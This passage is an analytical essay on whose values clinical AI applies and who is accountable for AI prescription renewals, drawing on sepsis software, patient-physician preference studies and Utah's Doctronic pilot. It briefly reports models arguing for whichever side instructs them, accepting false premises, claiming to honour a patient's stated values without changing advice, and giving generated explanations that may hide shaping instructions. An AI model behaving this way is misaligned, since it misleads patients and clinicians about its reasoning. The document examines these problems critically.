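The "AI Clinician", a well-known example, recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and, if their blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors to raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and doctors still debate how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

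In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to this problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the most reward. The software learned from intensive care records, which the researchers divided into four-hour periods. The treatment in each period consisted of a total volume of fluid and a maximum dose of vasopressor. The researchers rewarded survival and penalised death, so the value of a treatment could range from −100 to +100.

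Survival is a sensible target, and hospitals record it reliably. But a reward based only on survival counts a patient who survives with permanent kidney failure the same as one who recovers completely. A treatment that protected the kidneys without saving more lives would get no extra reward. The reward also doesn't suit a frail patient who would rather die than spend weeks on a ventilator. These problems arise because the reward leaves out kidney damage and time on a ventilator, even if the researchers had no view on how much either matters.

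Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, designed a different reward that combined critical factors in causing death with key indicators from treatment guidelines, to evaluate treatments more fully during training. This gives more information than survival alone, but it brings in the priorities of whoever wrote the guidelines. For example, doctors have traditionally aimed for a single blood pressure target in sepsis, which is gradually coming to look inappropriate, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Two teams could train software on the same records, make no programming errors, and still get different recommended doses because they had rewarded different things.

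A cut-off can hide a weight too. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a breast scan shows cancer, and recommends recalling the patient for a biopsy only above 70%. If missing a cancer is m times as bad as an unnecessary recall, recalling a patient with probability p of cancer is worthwhile when p × m > 1 − p. A 70% cut-off is therefore correct only if m is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, which means that an unnecessary recall is more than twice as bad as a missed cancer. Few patients would agree with that weighting, but someone who reads "no recall recommended" can't see it.

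The developer could show the probability and leave the cut-off to the doctor and patient. Or the program could set the cut-off based on what the patient has said beforehand about how she feels about each kind of error, with a default for patients who don't state a preference. A medication system could use the same options, since it also has to turn a risk of bleeding into "continue", "stop" or "ask a doctor". A fixed cut-off is simplest, but it applies the developer's weighting of the errors to every patient.

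Even a short formula can involve choices of this kind. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to decide when to reduce the doses of many drugs. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, but hospitals objected that it delayed access to kidney transplants and treated race as a biological category. A national task force eventually recommended a version without race, which balanced accuracy against fairness. An AI system that doses drugs by kidney function applies whichever version its developer used.

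### The growth hormone letters

A user can change the values a language model applies by changing its instructions. Yu and colleagues showed this with GPT-4 and an invented case of a short 14-year-old boy. His height had always been at the 10th percentile, so about 90% of boys his age were taller. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre, below the US cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use. He had no known genetic cause for his height, and his bones looked like those of a 15-year-old.

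People disagree about treating such a boy partly because they disagree about the right cut-off, but at least as much because they weigh the risks and benefits differently. A doctor might weigh two years of daily injections, with rare adverse effects, against little or no gain in adult height. The boy might think even two centimetres would be worth it, and the insurer, which has to pay, might not.

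GPT-4 strongly recommended starting growth hormone as soon as possible when it had the role of the boy's specialist, but refused to pay for it when it had the role of an insurance representative, saying the treatment was not medically necessary. It cited the boy's bone age in both letters, as evidence that time was running out in the specialist's and as evidence that he was growing as expected in the insurer's.

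Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes this as a change in the AI's moral and clinical judgement. That goes too far, because the instructions largely determined the conclusions. They told GPT-4 to ask the insurer to approve treatment when it played the specialist, and to discourage the boy from treatment when it played his parents in a third version. Only the insurer's instructions left the answer open, and the role was a strong hint. A good lawyer could have written all three letters without changing her mind. The exercise does show that a language model can write a fluent medical argument for whichever side gives the instructions.

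This matters for prior approval because the clinician usually sees the proposal but not the vendor's instructions. If an insurer supplied the renewal software, a single instruction to avoid unnecessary spending could slightly shift many proposals, each of which would still look medically reasonable.

A model with no special instructions also has default values. During training, people rank its answers, and those rankings shape what it later recommends. Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 40 contractors, recruited through crowdsourcing websites, to train InstructGPT, an earlier model. The company selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but 40 people can't represent everyone who might have to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed.

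### Tests of the values that models apply

Basu (2026) measured these defaults in GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using short cases derived from 98,759 anonymised notes on patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. He varied what the patients said about their values. All four models acknowledged these values, but their recommendations shifted only modestly. The models also differed in how aggressive their recommended treatment was by default.

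A model is not always wrong to shift its advice only modestly in response to a patient's values. If a drug prevents eight strokes and causes two extra bleeds, a good adviser should recommend it whether or not the patient fears bleeding. A test of whether a model responds too little needs cases in which the patient's values ought to change the answer. The differences between the models' defaults are harder to excuse, because a patient's treatment could depend on which company's model her clinic had bought. A model that writes "since avoiding bleeding matters most to you" before giving the advice it would have given anyway may lead both the patient and the approving doctor to believe that it has taken her wishes into account.

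Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, inferred models' weights from their choices. They had five commercial models compare pairs of artificial glucose profiles for people with type 1 diabetes. Very low glucose can make someone collapse within hours, while high glucose does most of its damage over years. If a model consistently prefers a profile with a lot of high glucose to one with a few dangerous lows, its choices reveal roughly how many hours of high glucose it treats as equal to one hour of low glucose. That ratio has the same function as w in the apixaban example. Since insulin lowers glucose, the ratio would also affect any advice the model gave about insulin doses.

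Ethical dilemmas are harder to score. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) audited language models on cases where principles conflict, such as respecting a patient's choice and protecting her from harm. Reasonable physicians often disagree sharply about these cases, so there can't be an answer key. A model that always gave the majority answer would look accurate, but it would fail every patient who shared the minority's values.

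One proposed remedy is to label clinical AI tools by the values built into them, since some may favour saving money and others patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces this proposal, which the Harvard researcher Isaac Kohane leads. Basu points out that no data existed to fill in such labels. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international effort to collect this data, including a study of the decisions people make, and think they should make, in a wide range of clinical situations.

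Labels would help a hospital choose between products but would do less for the individual patient. A tool labelled "cautious about bleeding" would give the wrong advice to a patient who thinks a stroke is four times as bad as a bleed, unless someone noticed the mismatch and corrected for it.

### Value-flexible AI and its critics

Before language models were in wide use, McDougall (2019) discussed this philosophical question in *Computer knows best?*, using the example of Watson for Oncology. This IBM system ranked cancer treatments for a particular patient as green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). The ranking was designed to prolong life as much as possible, but some patients with terminal cancer would choose comfort over more chemotherapy.

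McDougall sees two threats to shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes her goals. The values behind the computer's ranking of treatments aren't the patient's, and the ranking hides the fact that the decision involves values, because the computer appears to have worked out the right answer. She worries that this would bring back an older style of medicine in which the doctor decided what was best for the patient, with the computer in the doctor's place.

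McDougall argues that it isn't enough for the doctor and patient to discuss the list, because the patient would still be reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's values. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would take in the patient's goals before ranking the options. She thinks such a system could even improve on current practice by prompting doctors to ask about goals that they often fail to discuss.

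In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci objects that Watson was machine learning, not AI, and that calling it AI exaggerates the threat. This objection is weaker now, because language models do much of what he reserved for AI, such as conducting a conversation. He also argues that software with enough data can personalise treatment, and is better placed to take account of a patient's values than an overworked cancer doctor. He is closer to McDougall here than he suggests, since McDougall also wants systems that do this. They differ mainly in how confident they are that it will happen.

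Di Nucci's third objection, the most important one for medication, is that giving advice is different from making a decision. Watson advised, and the doctor and patient still decided together. He adds that doctors have always been able to pressure patients by the way they present options, so it is odd to start worrying only when a machine produces the list.

The distinction is sound, but it weakens as the system does more. If the woman's doctor asks a system about apixaban and then talks to her, the system has only advised. Under prior approval, the doctor receives a finished proposal and may accept it without talking to her, so the advice can become the decision in practice. Under later review, the system makes the decision itself. Di Nucci's defence of Watson therefore doesn't extend to a system that renews prescriptions on its own, and he himself says that delegating decisions could be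 ethically problematic.

Di Nucci worries that if a system mixes the patient's values into its calculation, as McDougall proposes, its advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical. If a value-flexible system told the woman's doctor only "stop apixaban", the doctor couldn't tell whether the reason was a high risk of bleeding or the woman's stated dread of it.

Under the threshold rule, a system can report its estimates of s and b, the patient's weight, and the resulting recommendation separately. The doctor can then check the estimates against the medical evidence and the weight with the patient. Decision analysis, the formal study of such choices, has separated probabilities from values in this way since the 1950s. A language model that gives its advice in a single paragraph usually mixes the two, so a clinic would have to require it to separate them.

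### Clinicians' values differ from patients' too

McDougall's complaint applies to doctors almost as much as to software. A doctor who approves apixaban proposals also has a value for w, which may be quite different from the patient's and which the doctor has probably never written down. If approval replaces a developer's hidden weight with a doctor's, it is unclear what the patient has gained. An AI system could ask every patient for her own weight and apply it the same way each time. On this view, the argument from values counts against prior approval, because it lets the doctor's preferences override the patient's.

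Devereaux and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for this objection. They interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation in Nova Scotia, Canada, and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. None of the patients had taken warfarin or had a stroke. An interviewer showed each person flip charts that alternated between large and small benefits until the person's answer changed from yes to no.

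The patients were keener on treatment than the physicians. If warfarin prevented one stroke per 100 patients over two years, 74% of the patients would take it, but 38% of the physicians would recommend it. The researchers also asked how many extra bleeds each group would accept if warfarin prevented eight strokes. The average was 17.4 for patients and 10.3 for physicians, and 57% of the patients accepted 22, the highest number offered.

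Someone who accepts 22 bleeds to avoid eight strokes thinks a stroke is at least 2.75 times as bad as a bleed. The physicians' average answer implies a weight of about 1.3. In the illustrative case, where the threshold was 2.2, most of these patients would want the drug, but the average physician would advise against it.

The physicians also disagreed with one another. In a commentary published with the study, Tom Fahey, a lecturer in primary health care, notes that the number of acceptable bleeds ranged from one to 22 in both groups. In a borderline case, whether the woman got her apixaban could therefore depend on which doctor handled the request. Physicians who had treated more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeding, so experience may bring doctors' views somewhat closer to those of patients, though the study can't show that experience is the cause.

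These results have limitations. Fahey points out that different people interviewed the two groups, and that the patients' interviews took much longer. The patients had also never had a stroke or a serious bleed from treatment, and people who have bled on warfarin report a markedly lower quality of life. A woman who told her doctor three years ago that she didn't mind the risk of bleeding may feel differently after a bleed sends her to an emergency department.

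Not all later studies found the same gap. In 2015, Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues asked 96 patients and 96 physicians how many extra bleeds they would accept to avoid three strokes (*Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*). The median answer was ten in both groups. But patients' answers ranged from zero to 100 and physicians' from zero to 50, and one cluster of patients would accept more than 35, with no similar cluster among the physicians. A doctor whose preferences match the typical patient's could therefore still differ greatly from the patient she is treating.

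*Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) also found this gap. In the study, 152 patients and 164 physicians chose repeatedly between treatments with different risks. Patients weighted a disabling stroke 2.6 times as heavily as a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians weighted the two equally. Some of the researchers worked for Janssen and Bayer, which sell an anticoagulant and would benefit if patients wanted more protection against strokes. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the Canadian result, and the physicians' equal weighting matches that of the patient in the illustrative case who should refuse the drug.

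A doctor has to ask each patient how they weigh a stroke against a bleed, and Fahey observes that doctors often don't. *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation, Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment*, an international survey, found, as most other studies have, that patients put avoiding a stroke ahead of avoiding a bleed. But that only means that w is greater than one for most people, and in the illustrative case it has to exceed 2.2. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation*, a literature review, reports that if patients' preferences alone decided, fewer patients would take anticoagulants than guidelines recommend.

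### Could an AI system ask the patient?

Yu and colleagues describe several established ways to measure how much someone values a state of health. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for certain in a state worse than normal health and a gamble that gives normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the person has no preference, and that value of p is the "utility" of the worse state, on a scale where normal health is 1 and death is 0.

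Suppose the woman is indifferent when p is 0.80 for life after a stroke and 0.95 for life after a serious bleed, both lasting equally long. Her loss would be 0.20 from the stroke and 0.05 from the bleed, so w is 4 and she should take the drug in the illustrative case. If she had said 0.90 for the bleed, her loss from it would be 0.10, w would be 2, and the recommendation would reverse. Few people could say with confidence whether the highest chance of death they would accept to avoid the effects of a bleed is 5% or 10%.

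The method used to measure patients' preferences can also change the recommended treatment. Devereaux and colleagues cite a study in which standard decision analysis and their own flip-chart approach often led to different recommendations for the same patients. When patients saw both results, more than twice as many said they would rely on the flip-chart result as on the decision-analysis result. Yu and colleagues add that such measurements depend on how the interviewer words the question and take too long for routine care.

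The interviews with patients in Nova Scotia lasted 64 minutes on average, including consent and a short test of mental function. No primary care doctor could spend that long on a prescription renewal, but an AI system could if the patient were willing. It could also ask the question in two different ways and report when the answers conflict, which a busy doctor is unlikely to do.

It would be harder for the system to tell a patient's values from her mistakes. Devereaux and colleagues describe a study in which patients who turned down warfarin did not see themselves as at risk of a stroke, even though the interview had just shown them that they were. Such a patient may dread strokes but not believe that she will have one, and her refusal would look like that of someone with a low w. A good doctor might notice the misunderstanding from a casual remark and go over the risk again. Language models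 can do this too, but the drug-name experiments of Chen and colleagues showed that some models go along with false premises even when they have the facts to correct them. A model trained to respect patients' preferences could record the misunderstanding as a preference and act on it.

Testing patients' understanding would catch some of these cases. The Nova Scotia researchers gave each participant two test questions, one of which offered a drug that increased bleeding and did nothing to prevent strokes. They excluded anyone who chose that drug. A renewal system could ask similar questions and send the patient to a clinician if the answers made no sense.

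Preferences are also harder to interpret at renewal, because people tend to adjust their opinions to fit what they already do. Devereaux and colleagues think this explains why patients who take warfarin are more enthusiastic about it than patients who don't. After three years on apixaban, the woman may say that strokes worry her far more than bleeds partly because she has been taking a drug to prevent strokes. Her answer still counts, but it is weaker evidence that the original choice was right for her.

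### The patient's say and the clinician's approval

The argument from values supports giving the patient a say much more directly than it supports requiring a clinician's approval. If the problem with a medication system is that it weighs outcomes by somebody else's values, the remedy is to find out how the patient weighs them and use that instead. A doctor who reviews proposals from a queue without knowing what the patient wants does not solve this problem, and may make it worse by refusing a drug the patient would have chosen.

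A clinician's involvement helps when it includes a conversation with the patient. The doctor can find out whether a refusal comes from the patient's values or a misunderstanding, describe what life after a stroke is like, and suggest an option that wasn't in the proposal. An AI system may come to do these things well, and it has more time for them. But Basu's results suggest that models don't yet reliably adjust their advice to a patient's stated values, so it would be rash to assume that a system has used those values just because it asked about them.

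Some choices also involve more than one person's values. The short boy, his parents and the insurer may each want something different, and measuring how much each of them values each outcome would not show whose values should count. More commonly, a patient with a mild infection may reasonably want antibiotics just in case, but each unnecessary course encourages resistant bacteria that harm other people. Somebody has to decide between these interests, either case by case or in a rule made beforehand, which raises the question of who is accountable for that decision.

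The role of values in these choices doesn't mean that a clinician must approve every proposal. With a mild acne cream, the patient can weigh clearer skin against irritation and stop if she changes her mind. There is also little to discuss when the facts nearly settle the choice, as when treatment would prevent eight strokes and cause two bleeds. At renewal, a patient's earlier choice can stand unless something has changed, and the system can ask her whether a bleed, a fall or anything else has made her think differently about the drug.

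A case needs both the patient's say and a clinician's approval when reasonable weights lead to different answers and a wrong choice could do serious harm. Software could identify many of these cases by repeating the calculation with a range of weights. With 0.67 strokes avoided and 1.5 bleeds added, the recommendation changes as w goes from 1 to 4, so the system should send the case to a clinician who will talk to the patient. With eight strokes avoided and two bleeds added, the recommendation is the same across that range.

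The system would also have to vary its medical estimates. If the number of strokes avoided could range from 0.4 to 1.0, the threshold could range from 3.75 down to 1.5. Even a patient who is certain that a stroke is three times as bad as a bleed could not then be sure which choice suits her. An overconfident model would report 0.67 as if it were exact and would not refer her on.

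## What does accountability require, and does a signature provide it?

Suppose a hospital took the woman off apixaban after a bleed. A month later, an AI system with no access to the discharge letter proposed renewing the drug, and a doctor working through a queue accepted the proposal in 20 seconds. The woman took the tablets, bled again and spent a week in hospital. She may want to know what went wrong, to receive money for her losses, and to hear that the next patient won't suffer the same error. The doctor appears accountable because their name is on the prescription, but after spending only 20 seconds on her case, they can't offer her much of this.

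### The parts of accountability

Accountability is someone's duty to explain a decision, answer for it and bear consequences if it was wrong. Liability, the legal duty to compensate a person harmed, is one part of it. An insurer could pay the woman in full without anybody finding out why the system missed the letter. A developer could fix the fault within a day and never pay her.

Accountability for a medication decision requires five things. Someone must be able to explain the decision, and someone must have had the knowledge and power to change it. A court, regulator or employer must be able to sanction whoever was at fault. Someone must be able to compensate the patient, and someone must be able to prevent a repeat.

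| | AI system | Developer | Hospital or clinic | Approving clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | Can write reasons, which may not be the real ones | Has the logs, instructions and test results | Knows why it chose the system and how it set it up | Can explain why she accepted the proposal, but not how it arose |
| Know enough and have the power to change it | Could have escalated | Could have changed the system, but did not know this patient | Could have connected the records or allowed more time | Could have refused, if she had the records and the time |
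| Face a sanction | Has nothing to lose | Lawsuits, fines, loss of permission to operate | Lawsuits, fines, loss of accreditation | Lawsuits, loss of her job or licence |
| Compensate the patient | Owns nothing | Yes, if it has money or insurance | Usually has insurance | Usually has insurance |
| Prevent a repeat | Only if someone changes it | For every patient | For its own patients | For the cases she sees |

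The AI system meets the requirements of accountability least well. It can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is more generated text and may leave out what shaped the proposal, such as an insurer's instruction to avoid unnecessary spending. Sanctions don't work on it either. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) favours licensing AI systems somewhat as states license doctors, with competence tests before they enter practice and continued monitoring afterwards. A regulator could then withdraw a bad system's licence, which would protect later patients, but the developer would bear the financial loss.

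The best argument for prior approval is that the clinician is the only party in the table who might have looked at this woman's case before the renewal took effect. The developer could have built a better system and the hospital could have connected it to the discharge letters, but neither could have stopped this prescription on the day.

The doctor who signs is badly placed to prevent the next error, though. Suppose 20 doctors share 1,000 renewals a month, and five of the proposals are wrong. At least 15 of the doctors will see no wrong proposal that month, and the others will probably see one each. A doctor who catches one can correct it, but she can't tell whether it was an isolated error or one of five with the same cause. Only someone who collects the errors from all 20 doctors can find that out, and only the developer can change the system.

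### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers fear that we may have nobody to hold responsible for what learning machines do. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use this to decide whom to blame. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so a person who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

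A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The building's owner did not choose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

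In a footnote, Matthias rejects what amounts to prior approval for software that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for places without such an expert. If every machine came with one, he writes, nobody would need the machine.

He is too quick here, at least about medication. If a doctor needs ten minutes to work up a renewal but two minutes to check a good proposal, the machine is useful even though she checks everything. The objection is stronger where no doctor is available. Doctronic relied on this point in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, noting that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas.

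Language models also differ from the lift because a developer can usually freeze a version, test it, and know that the clinic is running the same one. Nobody can predict what the model will propose for each new patient, but the developer can measure how often it is wrong. A company that knows this error rate and releases the system anyway has accepted those errors. Similarly, a drug manufacturer can't say which patient will have a bad reaction, but we still expect it to test the drug and warn about the risk. Matthias allows for something like this when he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

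*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Daniel Tigard holds that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. John Danaher goes further and argues that a gap can be welcome when every option requires a serious moral sacrifice, because a person who must make such a choice carries a heavy burden.

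Danaher's point has some force in a borderline anticoagulant case. If a doctor and patient reasonably choose apixaban and the patient bleeds, or reasonably stop it and she has a stroke, blaming the doctor achieves little. But the renewal after the hospital's letter happened because someone failed to connect two records, which is not a tragic choice. Even when nobody deserves blame, the patient needs an explanation and may need money. Matthias mentions that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A patient can therefore receive compensation when nobody is to blame, but somebody has to arrange it beforehand.

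### When is a person in control?

Prior approval is supposed to close the gap by putting a person in control of each decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what control has to involve before we can hold someone responsible. They write mainly about weapons but intend their answer to apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

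They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person may have a button to press but lack the information to decide whether to press it, or the button may affect only a minor part of what happens. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. A doctor who accepts a proposal every minute while working from a partial record fits this description fairly well.

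Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who properly understands both the system and the moral significance of using it.

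The renewal of the woman's apixaban fails the tracking condition because the hospital's good reason for stopping the drug had no effect on the proposal. The doctor's approval doesn't fix this if she sees only the pharmacy record that the system used. If she also wrongly believes that the system has checked the hospital's letters, the outcome can't be traced to a proper understanding on her part either.

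Utah's AI office proposed that a system screen patients for bleeding before each apixaban refill. Such a system would respond to the relevant fact, whether the patient is bleeding, even if no doctor reads the routine cases, provided that the patient answers correctly. Its decisions may also be traceable to the physician who wrote and tested the questions. On this theory, a well-designed system without prior approval can be under better human control than a badly designed one that requires it.

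The debate about weapons contains the same disagreement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views. On the first, commanders keep meaningful control by planning properly under NATO's targeting procedures, which corresponds to using a tested renewal protocol. On the second, an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, which corresponds to prior approval. Their theory allows either, depending on what the people involved know and can change.

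### Blame without control

A responsibility gap means that nobody answers for the harm, but it could be just as bad if the wrong person does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Tom Lawton and colleagues have similarly warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI.

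*Artificial intelligence in health care*, which examines the sepsis software described earlier, explains why this could happen. Clinicians have less control over such a system's decisions than over their own, and less understanding of how it reaches them. The paper concludes that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability, and that developers and safety engineers should share in it.

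A doctor's schedule alone can make careful review impossible. Suppose she has two hours to review 120 proposals, and a careful review of each takes five minutes. She would need ten hours. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, she will meet a wrong one about every second session, and if she misses it, the record will show that she approved it but not that she had only one minute to review it.

A doctor who signs a proposal she can't check is responsible for that choice if she could realistically have refused, just as a surgeon is responsible for agreeing to operate while exhausted. But if the doctor's employer set the quota and would replace her for falling behind, the employer controlled the quality of the review at least as much as she did, and should answer for it. Whether the threat of blame makes reviewers more careful is a separate, empirical question.

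Medicine already divides responsibility more sensibly for laboratory tests. A doctor who adjusts a dose according to a kidney test relies on a laboratory that she can't inspect. We blame the laboratory if it mixed up two samples, but we blame the doctor if she misread a correct result or accepted one so odd that any doctor would have repeated the test. Responsibility for AI proposals could be divided the same way, with the developer answering for errors that a careful doctor could not have noticed. This works for laboratories because they accept responsibility for their results, which a company has not done if it tells doctors to verify everything its system produces.

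Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal responsibility, such as criminal guilt, require knowledge and a real opportunity to act otherwise. They warn that if lawmakers assign these forms to someone who had neither, the result may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. A rule that some doctor must always be responsible could therefore leave no doctor whom a court can hold responsible.

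### Malpractice and product liability

In the United States, a patient who sues a clinician for malpractice usually has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and injured her as a result. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. An AI proposal is one of those circumstances, but following it doesn't by itself excuse the clinician.

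| The AI proposal | What the clinician does | What a court would probably ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it, and the patient is injured | Would a careful clinician have noticed the error? |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Usually nothing, unless the delay or her own choice of drug does harm |
| Right | Rejects it, and the patient is injured | Would a careful clinician have had a good reason to refuse? |
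| Right | Accepts it, and a known side effect occurs | Was the choice reasonable, and did the patient know of the risk? |

If the doctor could have opened the discharge letter with one click, she would have difficulty defending her approval of the woman's apixaban. If she had only the pharmacy record, her position might be little better, because the patient's lawyer could ask why she renewed an anticoagulant for a 78-year-old without finding out more. A missing kidney test would raise the same issue, because a careful doctor would have ordered one.

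The table also suggests that doctors have an incentive to accept the system's proposals. A doctor who rejects a correct proposal leaves a written record that she overruled good advice, while one who accepts an incorrect proposal can at least point out that the system recommended it. If doctors expect juries to be more lenient when they follow the system, they will be reluctant to overrule it, which would weaken the check that prior approval is meant to provide. But juries might equally be harsh on a doctor who seems to have let a computer do her job.

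Product liability concerns the maker instead. A patient may claim that a product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault, or inadequate warnings. Matthias's exploding candle is an example. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts it as one. The patient must still show that the system was defective, and one wrong proposal doesn't prove a defect if no system could avoid all errors.

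Prior approval can make it harder to win a claim against the developer. For prescription drugs, American courts often let a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then supposed to tell the patient what they need to know. An AI company could try the same defence, arguing that it told doctors to verify every proposal and that this doctor didn't. If that succeeded, the approval step would have moved liability away from the party that can fix the system.

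Courts can also divide the blame. Suppose the woman's losses are $200,000, and a jury finds the developer 70% at fault and the doctor 30%. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $140,000 and the doctor's insurer owes $60,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the woman gets only the $60,000. Where the law lets her collect everything from either defendant, the doctor's insurer may then have to pay the full $200,000, including $140,000 for a fault the doctor could not have corrected.

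The doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that American courts have not worked out whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She saw little evidence that many such claims were coming. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also describes the rules as unsettled and advises clinicians to assess their own exposure on the assumption that they may share responsibility with the system.

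### Who answers under Utah's agreement?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, is a useful test because it treats licensing, liability and the state's own risk separately. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline doctors, agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for the AI's renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms.

The same promise covers some of the company's clinicians. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's terms, the division will not act against a provider who relies on the AI, is involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

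The licensing authority's agreement not to discipline the provider is fair to her, since it would be odd to punish her for a decision she did not make. It also means that the patient learns very little from her name on the prescription. Her name suggests that she weighed the case, but she may never have seen it.

Read literally, the condition about contact takes the protection away from a doctor who telephones the woman to ask about bleeding, while a doctor who never speaks to anyone keeps it. A reasonable explanation is that a doctor who talks to a patient is practising medicine in the ordinary way and should follow the ordinary rules. But the condition also gives a cautious doctor a reason not to call. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), physicians approve every renewal during the pilot's first phase. Because their role is more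 than nominal, it is unclear how far the promise protects them.

The promise concerns licensing only. A harmed patient can still seek any legal remedy, and Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. It must also cover the costs if anyone sues the two state agencies or their staff over the pilot. This protects taxpayers, but it gives the woman no additional money and doesn't cover the approving doctor. Doctronic must have the financial resources to run the system responsibly, but the clause requiring this sets no amount.

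Utah could have asked Doctronic for more. According to the National Law Review, the state's AI law allows agreements like this one to include restitution to users and civil fines. The Doctronic agreement mostly leaves injured patients to sue in the ordinary courts, where they would have to argue the unsettled questions about AI at their own expense.

The terms on explanation are mixed. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. But the agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to create medical records and make them available to the patient. An investigator could probably reconstruct why the system renewed the apixaban, but the woman might need a lawyer to find out. She would at least know where to complain, because the company must give every user the state office's contact details before the renewal begins.

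The main sanction is the loss of permission. Either the company or the state office that approved the pilot can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the normal rules apply again. The Utah Medical Licensing Board has the most medical expertise in this arrangement, but it can't end the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, and state officials refused, noting that the board's role is advisory.

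To prevent repeat errors, Doctronic must report to the state every month, including complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal. It relies on someone telling it about harm, so if the woman's second bleed takes her to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic, the company may not find out. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thinks the pilot deserves serious consideration because many patients struggle to get renewals, but she criticises the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has posted its own updates in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but they rely heavily on data from the company.

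Mello also criticizes Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaim liability for harm that its products cause. The state has preserved patients' right to sue, but the company asks them to accept terms that try to limit what they can sue for. American courts have sometimes refused to enforce such waivers in medical care, but it is uncertain whether they would do the same when the defendant is a software company.

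Doctronic also says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, which it calls the first of its kind. This is better than no cover, but liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If the disclaimer in the terms of service held up in court, the company would owe nothing and the policy might pay nothing. The policy's limits and exclusions could also reduce any payment. A patient can rely on the policy only if the company drops the disclaimer for prescription renewals or the state makes it do so.

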